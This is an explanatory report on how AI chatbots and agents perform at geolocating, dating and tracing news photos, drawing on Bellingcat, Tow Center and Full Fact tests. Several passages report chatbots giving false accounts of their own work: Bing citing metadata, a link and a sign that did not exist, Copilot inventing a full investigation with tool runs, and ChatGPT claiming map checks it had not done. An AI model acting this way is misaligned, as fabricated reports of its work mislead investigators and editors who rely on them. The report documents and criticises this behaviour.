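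### The 2023 test of Bing and Bard

Bellingcat published the first round of tests, *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, in 2023. Dennis Kovtun, a summer fellow, gave photos of Edmonton and Ottawa to Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard and asked for coordinates. Kovtun removed the metadata but told the chatbots the city and the date, because investigators often know the general area before they start. A person could locate the scenes by hand without much trouble.

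Neither chatbot could identify the locations alone. Bing placed a photo of Edmonton's city hall at a bridge over the river, although the photo showed no bridge. It answered correctly after Kovtun described the building's glass pyramid roof. For a photo of a shopping centre on the same square, Bard chose a park. It said the park was home to an Edmonton science centre that doesn't exist, and linked to a real one in Vancouver. The chatbots also couldn't recognise company logos. Bard mistook the Toronto Dominion Bank's logo for Spotify's.

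Bing came closest with a street corner in Ottawa. It listed the steps that a human investigator would take and then reported having taken them:

- It gave the camera model and exposure settings and stated that the flash was off, although the file contained no such data.
- It linked to a Flickr album as the result of a reverse image search. The link was dead, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.
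- It described a sign reading "Parliament Hill" that was not in the photo.

The coordinates were about 200 metres from the true spot. A benchmark with a 1 km threshold would have counted them as correct, even though Bing had made up much of the evidence for them. Bing's account would have looked to a reader like a documented geolocation.

Bard was more cautious, and after a lot of prompting it named the right market district in Ottawa. But Kovtun corrected it at each step and could recognise the answer as roughly right only because the area was familiar, so an investigator with a photo of an unknown place couldn't do the same.

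### Two rounds in 2025

Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 post in which Eliot Higgins wrote that the latest chatbot models had "improved dramatically" since 2023 at geolocation and chronolocation. Higgins compared the change to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one, because the job goes faster but someone still has to check the result.

In June, Bellingcat ran 500 trials, giving 20 models the same 25 holiday photos. Staff had taken the photos on every continent, in cities and in remote countryside, and only some showed signs, roads or distinctive buildings. As a control, Bellingcat used Google Lens, the reverse image search that investigators already used. A few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, "but not by much", and all the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best.

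Including Lens as a control makes the test more informative than a ranking of chatbots alone. Lens is free and returns pages that an investigator can open and compare with the photo, while a chatbot that performs only as well gives the investigator less to check.

For the August round, Bellingcat tested 24 models on the remaining photos and scored each answer from 0 to 10. An accurate and specific answer, such as the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark, earned 10, and making no attempt earned 0. Like many benchmarks, this scale penalizes a model for declining to answer.

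Google AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that answers with a language model, came first. It was the only model to identify a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Most of the older models had recognised the country but chosen Scheveningen, a better-known resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. A hurried person could make the same mistake, but checking where the wheel stands would have exposed it.

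AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5, yet it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research. So a result for one product may not hold for another from the same company, even if their underlying models are closely related.

OpenAI's new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. o4-mini-high had identified the street in one city photo, but GPT-5 in its slower "Thinking" mode placed it in the wrong country. Both GPT-5 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro placed the Noordwijk photo in France. Bellingcat tried Pro on only five of the most difficult photos, so there is little evidence about that version. Still, a newsroom that had tested ChatGPT in June and relied on it in August would have been using a weaker tool, possibly without knowing it.

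Most of the 24 models made something up at least once, and even the best sometimes gave a wrong location with confidence.

### The October 2026 test

Bellingcat's next test, reported in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), used 52 previously unpublished photos, including more difficult ones, and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. A model could no longer get full marks for naming a neighbourhood, or give two towns as possible answers.

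Postma and Ramalho tested Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral models, the downloadable Kimi models, GeoSeer, and GeoClip, a specialised system that predicts locations but doesn't generate text. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least ten of the 52 photos within 1 km of the correct location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho write that, under specific conditions, these models narrowed down locations faster than a human could. But none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

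The models occasionally gave no answer. GeoSeer's fast version rejected four photos as unsuitable for geolocation, Mistral Large 4 declined one for lack of information, and Kimi K2.6 failed to produce coordinates for one. Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one photo. Unlike a timeout, a refusal for lack of information gives an investigator an assessment of the evidence in the photo.

Ten photos out of 52 is 19%, but with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 32%. Chance alone could make two models differ by several photos. Bellingcat's test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the top three. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, a chart of its own results, also shows 95% intervals, but with 6,000 photos, the interval around a share of 24% extends only about one percentage point in each direction.

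Bellingcat is also developing a set of skills and tools for general-purpose agents. Postma and Ramalho report promising results from preliminary tests.

### GeoGuessr points and the logarithmic score

Postma and Ramalho scored every answer in two ways. The first was the GeoGuessr formula, which Haas and colleagues had worked out by recording results from the game. On the world map it is approximately

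score(x) = 5000 · e^(−x / 1492.7)

where x is the error in kilometres. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and a guess 1,492.7 km away earns 5,000/e, or about 1,839.

The formula works well for large errors. A guess that is 200 km off earns about 4,373 points, and one that is 2,000 km off earns about 1,309. Close to the target, it hardly distinguishes between answers:

- An error of 0.5 km gives 5000 · e^(−0.000335), or about 4,998 points.
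- An error of 5 km gives 5000 · e^(−0.00335), or about 4,983 points.

The difference is 15 points, or 0.3% of the maximum. In a city, 5 km can separate one district from another. In 2023, Bing placed Edmonton's city hall at a bridge about 1.5 km away, an answer that would have earned about 4,995 points.

Bellingcat therefore added a second measure, the mean log score, which runs from 0 to 100. It depends on the logarithm of the error, so cutting the error to a tenth adds the same number of points at any distance. Between its upper and lower limits, such a score has the general form a − b · log₁₀(x), where x is the error and b is the number of points for each tenfold reduction.

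| Improvement in the guess | GeoGuessr points before | GeoGuessr points after | GeoGuessr gain | Gain on a logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 500 km to 50 km | 3,577 | 4,835 | 1,258 | b |
| From 5 km to 0.5 km | 4,983 | 4,998 | 15 | b |

Each score is useful at a different stage of an investigation. GeoGuessr points reward an answer in the right region, which helps most when an investigator doesn't know what country a video comes from. If the investigator already knows the town, as Kovtun assumed in 2023, the remaining task is to narrow the location down within a few kilometres, and only the logarithmic score shows much difference between models at that distance.

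### The Paper's ten photos

In November 2026 The Paper collected ten photos, each from a different country, from colleagues' phones, removed the location data and gave them to six tools with the same instructions. Four were general chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, and a fast version of DeepSeek. The other two were GeoSeer and the open-source geolocation tool Geo-Sleuth, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

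ChatGPT had the lowest median error, 0.39 km, followed by Geo-Sleuth with 0.63 km. Each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. Yet GeoSeer and Doubao came first and second on total GeoGuessr points. They were less precise on most photos but more consistent across the set.

Both rankings are correct. They differ because only the total reflects how far off the worst guesses are. A guess 5,000 km off earns about 175 points, so a tool with three misses of that size would lose roughly 14,500 of the 50,000 points available, however precise its other seven guesses were.

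A single guess can also change a median greatly. With ten photos, the median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest errors. Gemini placed five photos within 25 km and had a median of 259 km, so its sixth-best guess must have been about 500 km off. If that guess had also been within 25 km, Gemini's median would have been under 25 km. The Paper ran each test only once and warns that the results may be partly random. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so repeating the test with the same ten photos could rank the chatbots differently.

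Results also depend on the model version. The free version of Gemini that The Paper tested ran on Gemini 3 and was one of the two weakest tools by median error, whereas Gemini 4 Argon was among the best in Bellingcat's test a month earlier.

The most useful result for a newsroom is that the tools did not do best on the photo that The Paper's fact-checkers had ranked easiest before the test. It showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, and they ranked it easiest because it included a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building. Gemini placed it in Japan, which was the main reason the photo came only seventh by the tools' combined score. The highest-scoring photo was from Spain, and the fact-checkers had rated its difficulty five out of ten. All six tools placed it within 1 km, and their combined score of 29,997.12 out of 30,000 implies an average error of about 140 metres.

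Editors therefore can't use how hard a photo looks to decide which AI answers to check. Busy editors are most likely to accept an answer without checking when the photo seems easy, so they could miss mistakes like the Los Angeles one, which would be easy to catch if someone looked.

The tools also worked in different ways. ChatGPT and DeepSeek tended to search for a specific detail. For a seaside photo from Chile, ChatGPT identified a pier and found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started with the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist winds cross mountains. The Paper's fact-checkers use both approaches. They say searching quickly narrows the possible locations when a photo shows something man-made, but if the first guess is wrong, further searches tend to collect material that supports it. This happened when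 GeoPAVE placed a Melbourne photo in Munich.

The decree shows that Bahía Porvenir has the right kind of facilities, but many harbours have a pier and a promenade. To meet an investigator's standard, someone would still have to match this pier and the land behind it with other images of the bay.

When The Paper asked the chatbots how they had worked, some described using map tools that they had not fully used or could not fully access. ChatGPT later wrote that it had not actually matched the terrain in Google Earth. This is also the model's own account, which only a log of its tool calls could confirm.

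Geo-Sleuth gives its user more to check. According to its developer, it first collects metadata, any readable text and reverse image search results, and uses them to list candidate places. It then runs two analyses in parallel. One uses the sun, shadows, terrain, skyline and camera angle together with map data, and the other compares the photo with satellite images and street-level panoramas. The language model examines only the few best candidates. The final report gives coordinates, an error radius, supporting images and a confidence rating.

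This is much closer to what an editor needs than coordinates alone, and in this test it reduced median accuracy only slightly. The Paper suggests that the tool may be misled in natural landscapes, where many places look alike, because it depends on map and street imagery. Its error radius would also need a separate test to check that, when a report gives a radius of 500 metres, the true location usually falls inside it.

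### "Approaching superhuman" and "humans remain key"

Anthropic and Bellingcat got similar results, although Anthropic claimed that its models are approaching superhuman ability and Bellingcat wrote in its headline that humans remain key. Anthropic's best model placed about 24% of photos within 1 km, while several models in Bellingcat's test placed at least 19% that close. The best models in Bellingcat's test placed more than half the photos within 25 km, which Anthropic's best model did not. The comparison is rough because the photos and some of the models were different.

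Anthropic disagrees with Postma and Ramalho mainly about what counts as human performance. Anthropic used the quick guesses of GeoGuessr players as its standard, whereas Postma and Ramalho have in mind an investigator whose organisation depends on getting the exact spot right. The two sides disagree less about speed, since Postma and Ramalho accept that the best models can narrow down a location faster than a person in some conditions. A fairer comparison would give the same unpublished photos to models and trained investigators, allow both the same tools, and record how accuracy changes with time.

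The two organisations also had different reasons for testing. Anthropic wanted to know how much its models could help people who misuse them for surveillance or to find targets. A tool that finds the right street for one photo in four is already a concern there, because someone hunting a person can try many photos and follow up the promising answers, but a news organisation using the same tool would get the wrong street three times out of four.

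Postma and Ramalho argue that exact locations also matter in war, where a wrong one can kill people. This is a strong reason not to let a model choose a target, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's warning about misuse, because an armed group that doesn't care whether it hits the wrong house can still use an unreliable tool.

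## Benchmarks of dating a photo

After finding where an image was taken, an investigator still has to establish when. A wrong date can do as much damage as a wrong place, since people often post old images as new. Researchers have tested models on dates far less often than on locations, and in most benchmarks the model has to guess the date of a photo that comes without a claimed one. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley describe the investigator's task as "corroboration of the dates and times" of events, so investigators often start from a claimed date and check it, which is a different skill.

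### How investigators date an image

Investigators date a photo by establishing its earliest and latest possible dates. The earliest post they can find gives the latest possible date, but the photo could be older. People can upload a picture at any time after taking it, and an internet shutdown can delay uploads from a whole region, as Bellingcat's *Suncalc*, a guide to a sun-position tool, points out. To find the earliest possible date, investigators look for something in the picture that did not exist before a known day.

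Satellite images often supply both the earliest and latest possible dates. In *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism*, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) advises journalists to compare a changing feature, such as a building site, with historical satellite images and to log the result as a date range. In its example, the state of the construction places a video between 12 July and 1 August 2024. Bellingcat dated the Libyan executions in the same way.

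A sports match, a rally or a wall clock in the photo may narrow the date further, to the day or the hour. Vegetation indicates the season. Investigators can also compare the weather in the photo with records for the claimed day. This works better for excluding a date than for confirming one, because snow on the ground rules out a warm week but sunshine is common for much of the year. The EBU recommends checking any date against at least two independent sources or methods before publication.

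### Calculating the time from a shadow

Shadows can give the time of day, because the sun's height depends only on the place, the date and the time:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

- h is the sun's altitude, its angle above the horizon.
- φ is the latitude, positive in the north and negative in the south.
- δ is the sun's declination, the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon. It is 0° at the equinoxes, about +23.4° at the June solstice and −23.4° at the December solstice.
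- H is the hour angle, which measures how far the sun is from its highest point of the day. It changes by 15° an hour and is 0° at noon in solar time, the time a sundial shows.

Suppose a vertical pole 2 m high casts a shadow 3.46 m long on flat ground. Then tan h = 2/3.46 = 0.578, so the sun is 30° above the horizon and sin h = 0.5. The investigator doesn't need the real height of the pole, because only the ratio matters. Rearranging the formula gives the hour angle:

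cos H = (sin h − sin φ sin δ) / (cos φ cos δ)

At 50° north on an equinox, cos H is 0.5/0.643 = 0.778, so H is 38.9°, or 2 hours 36 minutes. At the June solstice, cos H is (0.5 − 0.766 × 0.398)/(0.643 × 0.917) = 0.331, so H is 70.7°, or 4 hours 43 minutes. H and −H have the same cosine, so each date has two solutions, one before noon and one after.

| Date, at 50° north | Morning solution | Morning shadow points | Afternoon solution | Afternoon shadow points |
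|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | 09:24 | north-west | 14:36 | north-east |
| June solstice | 07:17 | almost due west | 16:43 | almost due east |
| December solstice | none | – | none | – |

The December row is empty because the sun reaches only 16.6° that day. A shadow can therefore disprove a claimed date without establishing the right one.

The direction of the shadow separates morning from afternoon, provided the investigator knows which way the camera faced. Length and direction together usually narrow the date to two candidates, because the sun takes almost the same path on dates about equally far before and after a solstice, such as the March and September equinoxes. If a weather record or news report places the event on 20 March, and the shadow points north-west, the only time left is 09:24.

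A wrong location produces a wrong time without any sign of the error. If the pole stood at 40° north, the equinox solutions would be 08:43 and 15:17, about 41 minutes away from the first calculation. Each degree of longitude also shifts the conversion from solar time to clock time by four minutes. Investigators also have to allow for the time zone, daylight saving and a seasonal difference of up to about 16 minutes between sundials and clocks.

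Small location errors do little harm here. An error of 37 km, the median for the best model in Anthropic's test, would shift the result by only about two minutes at this latitude. But placing a Los Angeles photo in Japan would ruin the result. Dating a photo by satellite image also requires its exact location.

Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) lists four conditions for estimating the time of day from shadow lengths: a known place and date, an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera, level ground and little lens distortion. The method gave 09:37 for a photo from Jerusalem, while the camera had recorded 09:43. In a video of people watching an airstrike in Yemen, a man's shadow was 1.74 times his height, which gave a time of 16:14. The ratio would have been 1.51 fifteen minutes earlier and 2.02 fifteen minutes later. Bellingcat therefore recommends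 stating a window instead of a single time.

### TimeSpot

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of dating a photo from a single look. It uses 1,455 ground-level photos from 80 countries, avoiding landmarks and readable text. Models fill in nine fields for each photo, four about time (season, month, local time and phase of daylight) and five about place. The researchers took the correct answers from each photo's metadata and from calculations of the sun's position, and people then checked them against the picture. A local time counts as correct if it is within one hour.

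| Model or group | Time within 1 hour | Mean time error | Month correct | Season correct | Country correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 33.74% | 3 h 58 min | 38.88% | 58.02% | 68.34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.35% | 3 h 42 min | 19.17% | 47.17% | 62.00% |
| o4-mini | 23.91% | 4 h 04 min | 48.20% | 65.81% | 71.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 22.19% | 4 h 03 min | 24.26% | 51.13% | 77.59% |
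| Undergraduates | 41.92% | 2 h 41 min | 28.39% | 68.89% | 45.98% |
| Geology and geography graduates | 57.89% | 1 h 36 min | 46.06% | 86.56% | 67.89% |

Different models had the best scores for time (33.74%) and country (77.59%). Gemini identified the country correctly more often than the graduates did, but its estimate of the time was within an hour less often than the undergraduates' was. o4-mini scored slightly higher than the graduates on the month.

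Fifteen of the 27 models identified the daylight phase less accurately than a program that always answered "afternoon" would. Such a program would be right 40% of the time, because 584 of the 1,455 photos were taken in the afternoon.

Wasi and colleagues found that the models' time estimates clustered around common hours. For night scenes, the models tended to give a typical evening time such as 20:30. They also confused sunrise with sunset, which look alike in colour, in one case causing an error of about 11 hours. When tall buildings hid or distorted shadows in city streets, the models tended to guess a time that was too late. GPT-5-mini got the season right in about 60% of photos where sun and shadows were the main clue. Even with the most helpful type of clue, its time estimate was within an hour of the true time in fewer than 25% of photos.

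The researchers also report contradictions between fields, such as a season that doesn't fit the month in that hemisphere. They give rates of 18% to 30% for three models, but those figures seem to count answers with the right season and the wrong month, such as July instead of August, which need not be contradictory. Another column in the same table, apparently for the right month with the wrong season, is below 1% for all three models. If this reading is correct, the difference between the two columns should equal the gap between the share of seasons and the share of months each model got right, and it almost exactly does. Models do produce impossible combinations, but probably much less often than the published rates suggest.

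Wasi and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its share of correct answers. For commercial models, the gap was 0.021 to 0.042 for the continent and 0.038 to 0.063 for the daylight phase. For open models, it reached 0.095 to 0.110. All the models were overconfident on the finer questions about time. Still, with a gap of about five percentage points, users could tell fairly well from a commercial model's confidence that many of its daylight answers were wrong.

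All these models date from 2024 and 2025 and do not include Gemini 4 Argon or the others that did best in Bellingcat's October 2026 test, so the scores may well understate what current models can do. The human comparison is also limited because the graduates had only the picture. Neither they nor the models could use a known location, a known date or a sun calculator, as the Bellingcat author did in Jerusalem.

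### Naming the year

Other researchers have tested whether models can name the year, which would help more against recycled images. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *GTPred*, used 370 photos spanning more than 120 years. They took them from a website that explains the answers to TimeGuessr, a game in which players guess when and where a picture comes from. For a single year, the score is

score = max(0, 1 − |predicted year − true year| / T)

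where T is the largest error that still earns points. Where both the answer and the correct date are ranges of years, the score is the overlap divided by the total span. Gemini 3 Pro came first of 15 models with 0.876, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.588. The models had no internet access, but the photos and explanations had been online since 2024 and 2025, so some models may have seen them in training.

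One of the photos shows a rally with humorous signs, including one that refers to a member of the Beatles. That sign dates the photo to 1966 and helps to place it in Union Square, San Francisco, where crowds often gathered in the 1960s. GPT-5.1 missed the clue and got the location wrong. Models generally located photos better when they also had to work out the year, but having to work out the location did little to improve their answers about the year. Clothes, cars and posters can date a photo even if its location is unknown, but shadows can't.

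*Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing et al., 2026) reports errors in years, which are easier to interpret. On 1,028 photos from 1952 to 2025 with no visible dates, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact year 55.6% of the time and was off by 1.9 years on average. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6 years. Answering 2012 for every photo would have given an average error of almost ten years. With average errors of two to four years, a model could flag a 1990s photo posted as new, but it could not reliably distinguish a photo of last month's air strike from one of a strike in the same town a year earlier.

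The researchers also asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to rate its confidence in each year it estimated. It was right 58% of the time when it gave a confidence of 95 to 99 out of 100, but only 17% of the time when it gave 70 to 79. An editor could use these confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, but could not treat them as probabilities.

### Grey pictures and misplaced objects

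A model can date a photo correctly for a bad reason. Zhou and colleagues showed models pairs of colour photos and asked which was older, then repeated the question after converting one photo to greyscale and changing nothing else.

| Model | Both in colour | Older photo in grey | Newer photo in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
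| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |

When the newer photo was in grey, GPT-5.2 did little better than chance and InternVL did much worse. The models had evidently learned that grey pictures are old. This matters for verification because security cameras often record in grey at night, and anyone can turn a photo grey with a filter. The effect was smallest for pictures of electronics, where changes in design are a better clue to a photo's age.

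Zhou and colleagues then told five open models to consider whether their answer would stay the same if the colours were swapped. On average, this cut the accuracy gap between the two grey conditions from 48.5 to 27.5 percentage points. But the gap can also shrink because a model gets worse. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.1% when the older photo was grey, and barely changed, from 56.8% to 55.8%, when the newer photo was grey.

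Models can also notice a decisive clue and fail to use it. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted modern objects into 1,600 photos from 1870 to 1929 and asked whether each scene fitted its stated country and period. GPT-4o accepted 26% of the altered photos in which it correctly identified the object. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 9%, slightly fewer than the human participants' 11%. Traffic cones were the clearest case. On average, the 18 models recognised them in 93% of pairs but then rejected the scene only 20% of the time. These were again older models, but an investigator can check any system for the same failure by asking for the clues and the date separately.

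### Trained systems and calculation in code

Specialised software has not solved the problem of estimating the time of day either. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) trained a system that converts images, places and times into lists of numbers, so that a photo ends up close to its correct place and time. The system then picks the closest combination of month and hour. The training treats time as a circle, so that 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart, not 22. On webcams not used in training, the system was off by an average of 1.40 months and 2.72 hours. A version trained without locations had slightly larger errors of 1.52 months and 2.84 hours.

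GT-Loc beat earlier systems that were given the true location, but an average error of 2.72 hours is a weak result in absolute terms. The data excluded night pictures. If daytime pictures were spread evenly over twelve hours, always answering noon would be off by three hours on average.

All of these tests rely on a model's or system's impression of a picture. An agent that can run code could instead measure a shadow and solve the formula in a few lines of code. No published test appears to have checked the times that current agents get this way. Geo-Sleuth uses the sun and shadows in its analysis, but its paper scored only the locations. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve agents on land change in four decades of raw satellite records. This is close to how investigators date construction, but the agents did not have to date a photo.

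When a photo is dated by its shadows, errors probably come more from the measurements than from the arithmetic. Bellingcat describes SunCalc as very accurate but the measurements people enter as often questionable. A photo of a dustbin led CyLab, a Belgian cyber defence laboratory, to the same finding. *Shadow analysis #1* used real measurements of the bin and its shadow and reached the correct date and time, 18 March 2025 at 13:13. *Shadow analysis #2* used pixel measurements from the same picture. The bin was 388 pixels high and its shadow 394 pixels long, which put the sun at 44.6°, too high for March. Perspective had presumably shortened the shadow in the picture.

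An agent that made this mistake could produce correct code, a precise answer and a complete log for the wrong month. A useful test would therefore give agents photos with known places and dates, have them state a time window, and count how often the true time falls inside it. It would also have to include photos whose shadows can't support a calculation, to see whether the agents decline to answer.

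## Tests of tracing an image to its source

To trace an image to its source, investigators collect as many copies as they can find and sort them by date. The earliest copy helps to date the image, and investigators look at the account or outlet that posted it. They then try to establish whether the first poster made the image or only passed it on, and compare what that poster said about it with later captions.

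After a strike reportedly hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced a widely shared picture to the earliest copy it could find. The person behind the account that posted that copy said the picture was AI-generated. An editor who checked only whether the strike had happened would have had no reason to reject the picture.

An agency credit can also hide an image's origin. In March 2026 DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that *Der Spiegel* had received AI-manipulated images from three picture agencies. All three had got them from the French agency Abaca Press, which had got them from the Iranian agency SalamPix. Someone who found the images credited to three respected agencies might have mistaken one source for three.

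### Matching pixels and searching for words

Search engines such as TinEye and Google's image search look for copies of an image by turning its colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and searching their databases for similar ones. Most chatbots in 2025 instead wrote a description of the image and searched the web for those words, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains.

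A description can fit many pictures. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mistook a photo of a kitchen in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Both photos show a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, but an image fingerprint would have distinguished them.

For video, though, text search can work better than image search. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) ran 16 frames from each test video through Google Lens and kept the top ten results, which included the original video in 26% of cases. A system that searched by text and kept refining its queries found the original in up to 60% of cases, although it examined at most six candidates per video. Lens can match a frame that appears online as a thumbnail or cover image, but it doesn't reliably index frames from the middle of a video, whereas titles and descriptions are easy to search. An agent that traces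 video therefore needs both methods, and someone still has to compare the candidate with the clip.

### The Tow Center's test of ten press photos

In August 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published the most direct test of chatbots on this task. The researchers chose ten photos of news events by professional photojournalists and asked seven chatbots for the location, date and source of each. The seven were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking). Reputable outlets had published every photo, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

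An answer counted as correct only if it had the right location, date and photographer. Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) met that standard. GPT-5 did best and was right just over a quarter of the time. If each of the seven chatbots got 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six gave about three in total.

The chatbots named the location correctly more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. One mistake often led to others. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a photo of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, so they looked for the wrong date and photographer. Turning on a "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" mode produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

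One of the ten photos showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, and a reverse image search returns news articles that print it with a credit. Perplexity's Pro Search instead identified the flood from a Spanish-style number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, then searched for photographers who had covered it until it found Saiz. This was the only one of the ten photos that Pro Search got right. An editor would still have needed to find the published photo to know that Saiz took it.

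Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". A human fact-checker would know that someone wearing such a shirt may be somewhere else. Grok narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues pointed to Europe.

Copilot gave the worst answer in the test when asked about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, because it invented an entire investigation. It claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that had none, run the photo through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, used a Bellingcat tool for analysing shadows, and searched the records of the US Copyright Office. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. A careful investigator would do roughly the same checks, so a reader who looked only at the method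 might have trusted the answer. Two years earlier, Bing had done much the same with a street corner in Ottawa.

These scores are out of date. GPT-5 did better than the older models partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave links to pages containing the photo. By late 2026, many agents could do this routinely. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models, so their improvement has not been measured directly.

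### Real photos called fake and fake photos called real

The Tow Center also asked the chatbots whether each photo was real. All ten were, but every chatbot called at least one AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Some verdicts depended on whether the researchers uploaded the downloaded file or a screenshot of the photo.

In one of these mistakes, GPT-5 took its failure to find a photo as evidence that the photo was fake. It judged a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza to be AI-generated, explaining that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets, where such a striking scene would probably have appeared. But Reuters had published the photo.

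A false alarm of this kind can discredit evidence of a killing. Days after the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photo of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed it was authentic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Detection software makes similar mistakes. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT told NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make a real picture look synthetic. News images from conflict zones often have several of these features. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five pictures posted by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the politicians denied this. Google then updated the tool.

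Google's detector looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to its models' output. A watermark should be firmer evidence than a judgement about how a picture looks, but a chatbot can still misreport the result. According to Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026), Gemini missed the watermark in a video after a user had shown it an unmarked image earlier in the same chat. Several Lead Stories staff members reproduced the fault with other images and videos. Investigators who use Gemini for this check should start a new chat for each item.

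Chatbots also fail to recognize AI-generated images and videos. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots videos made with OpenAI's Sora, with the watermark removed. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report about a fake protest photo made with Gemini. Both Gemini and Copilot called the photo genuine.

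### Full Fact's 2026 trial

The closest thing to a 2026 follow-up is a trial that Full Fact began in February and reported in August. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, several of which involved more than one model.

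Of the 39, 33 came before publication, and Full Fact's list allows a rough breakdown:

| Type of error before publication | Number |
|---|---|
| Called a fake or edited picture or video real | 14 |
| Gave real footage the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| Took a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 |
| Errors about documents or written claims | 6 |

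The Tow Center used only authentic photos, so the only mistake a chatbot could make about authenticity was to call a real photo fake. Full Fact was mostly investigating false claims, so its chatbots had far more chances to accept a fake. The two results therefore don't show that chatbots became more trusting between 2025 and 2026. Calculating an error rate from the 39 errors would also require the total number of questions.

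In one of the errors, ChatGPT traced a video of a fire in Glasgow to the wrong source. It said the video matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. These details were all false for this video, but they are the kind an investigator hopes to get from tracing.

Some answers improved once Full Fact's article was online. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window now gave the correct answer. But two Gemini models still labelled an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The corrections show that the models can find and use a fact-checker's work, but that ability is little help to whoever has to check an image first.

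OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's use of their developer interfaces instead of their consumer apps. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. This is a serious objection, because a chatbot can't match an image it hasn't received. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact's articles were searchable by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have handled the claims when they were new.

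### What a real reverse image search changes

An agent with a real reverse image search can identify the Valencia photo by looking up its credit instead of inferring the flood from number plates, and it can give the editor a page to open. If a picture has a false caption, though, the matching pages may repeat it.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports errors in the AI-written summaries that Google Lens places above some of its search results. Full Fact searched for stills from misleading videos, and for at least ten clips the summary repeated a false claim or failed to identify the footage as not genuine. One summary described a crowded beach, apparently in Goa, as Dover Beach in England, and another described a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India flight that crashed in June 2025. Google said the fault lay in the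 search results, which had combined a correct visual match with false information. The false information came from ordinary reposts rather than pages planted to fool an AI.

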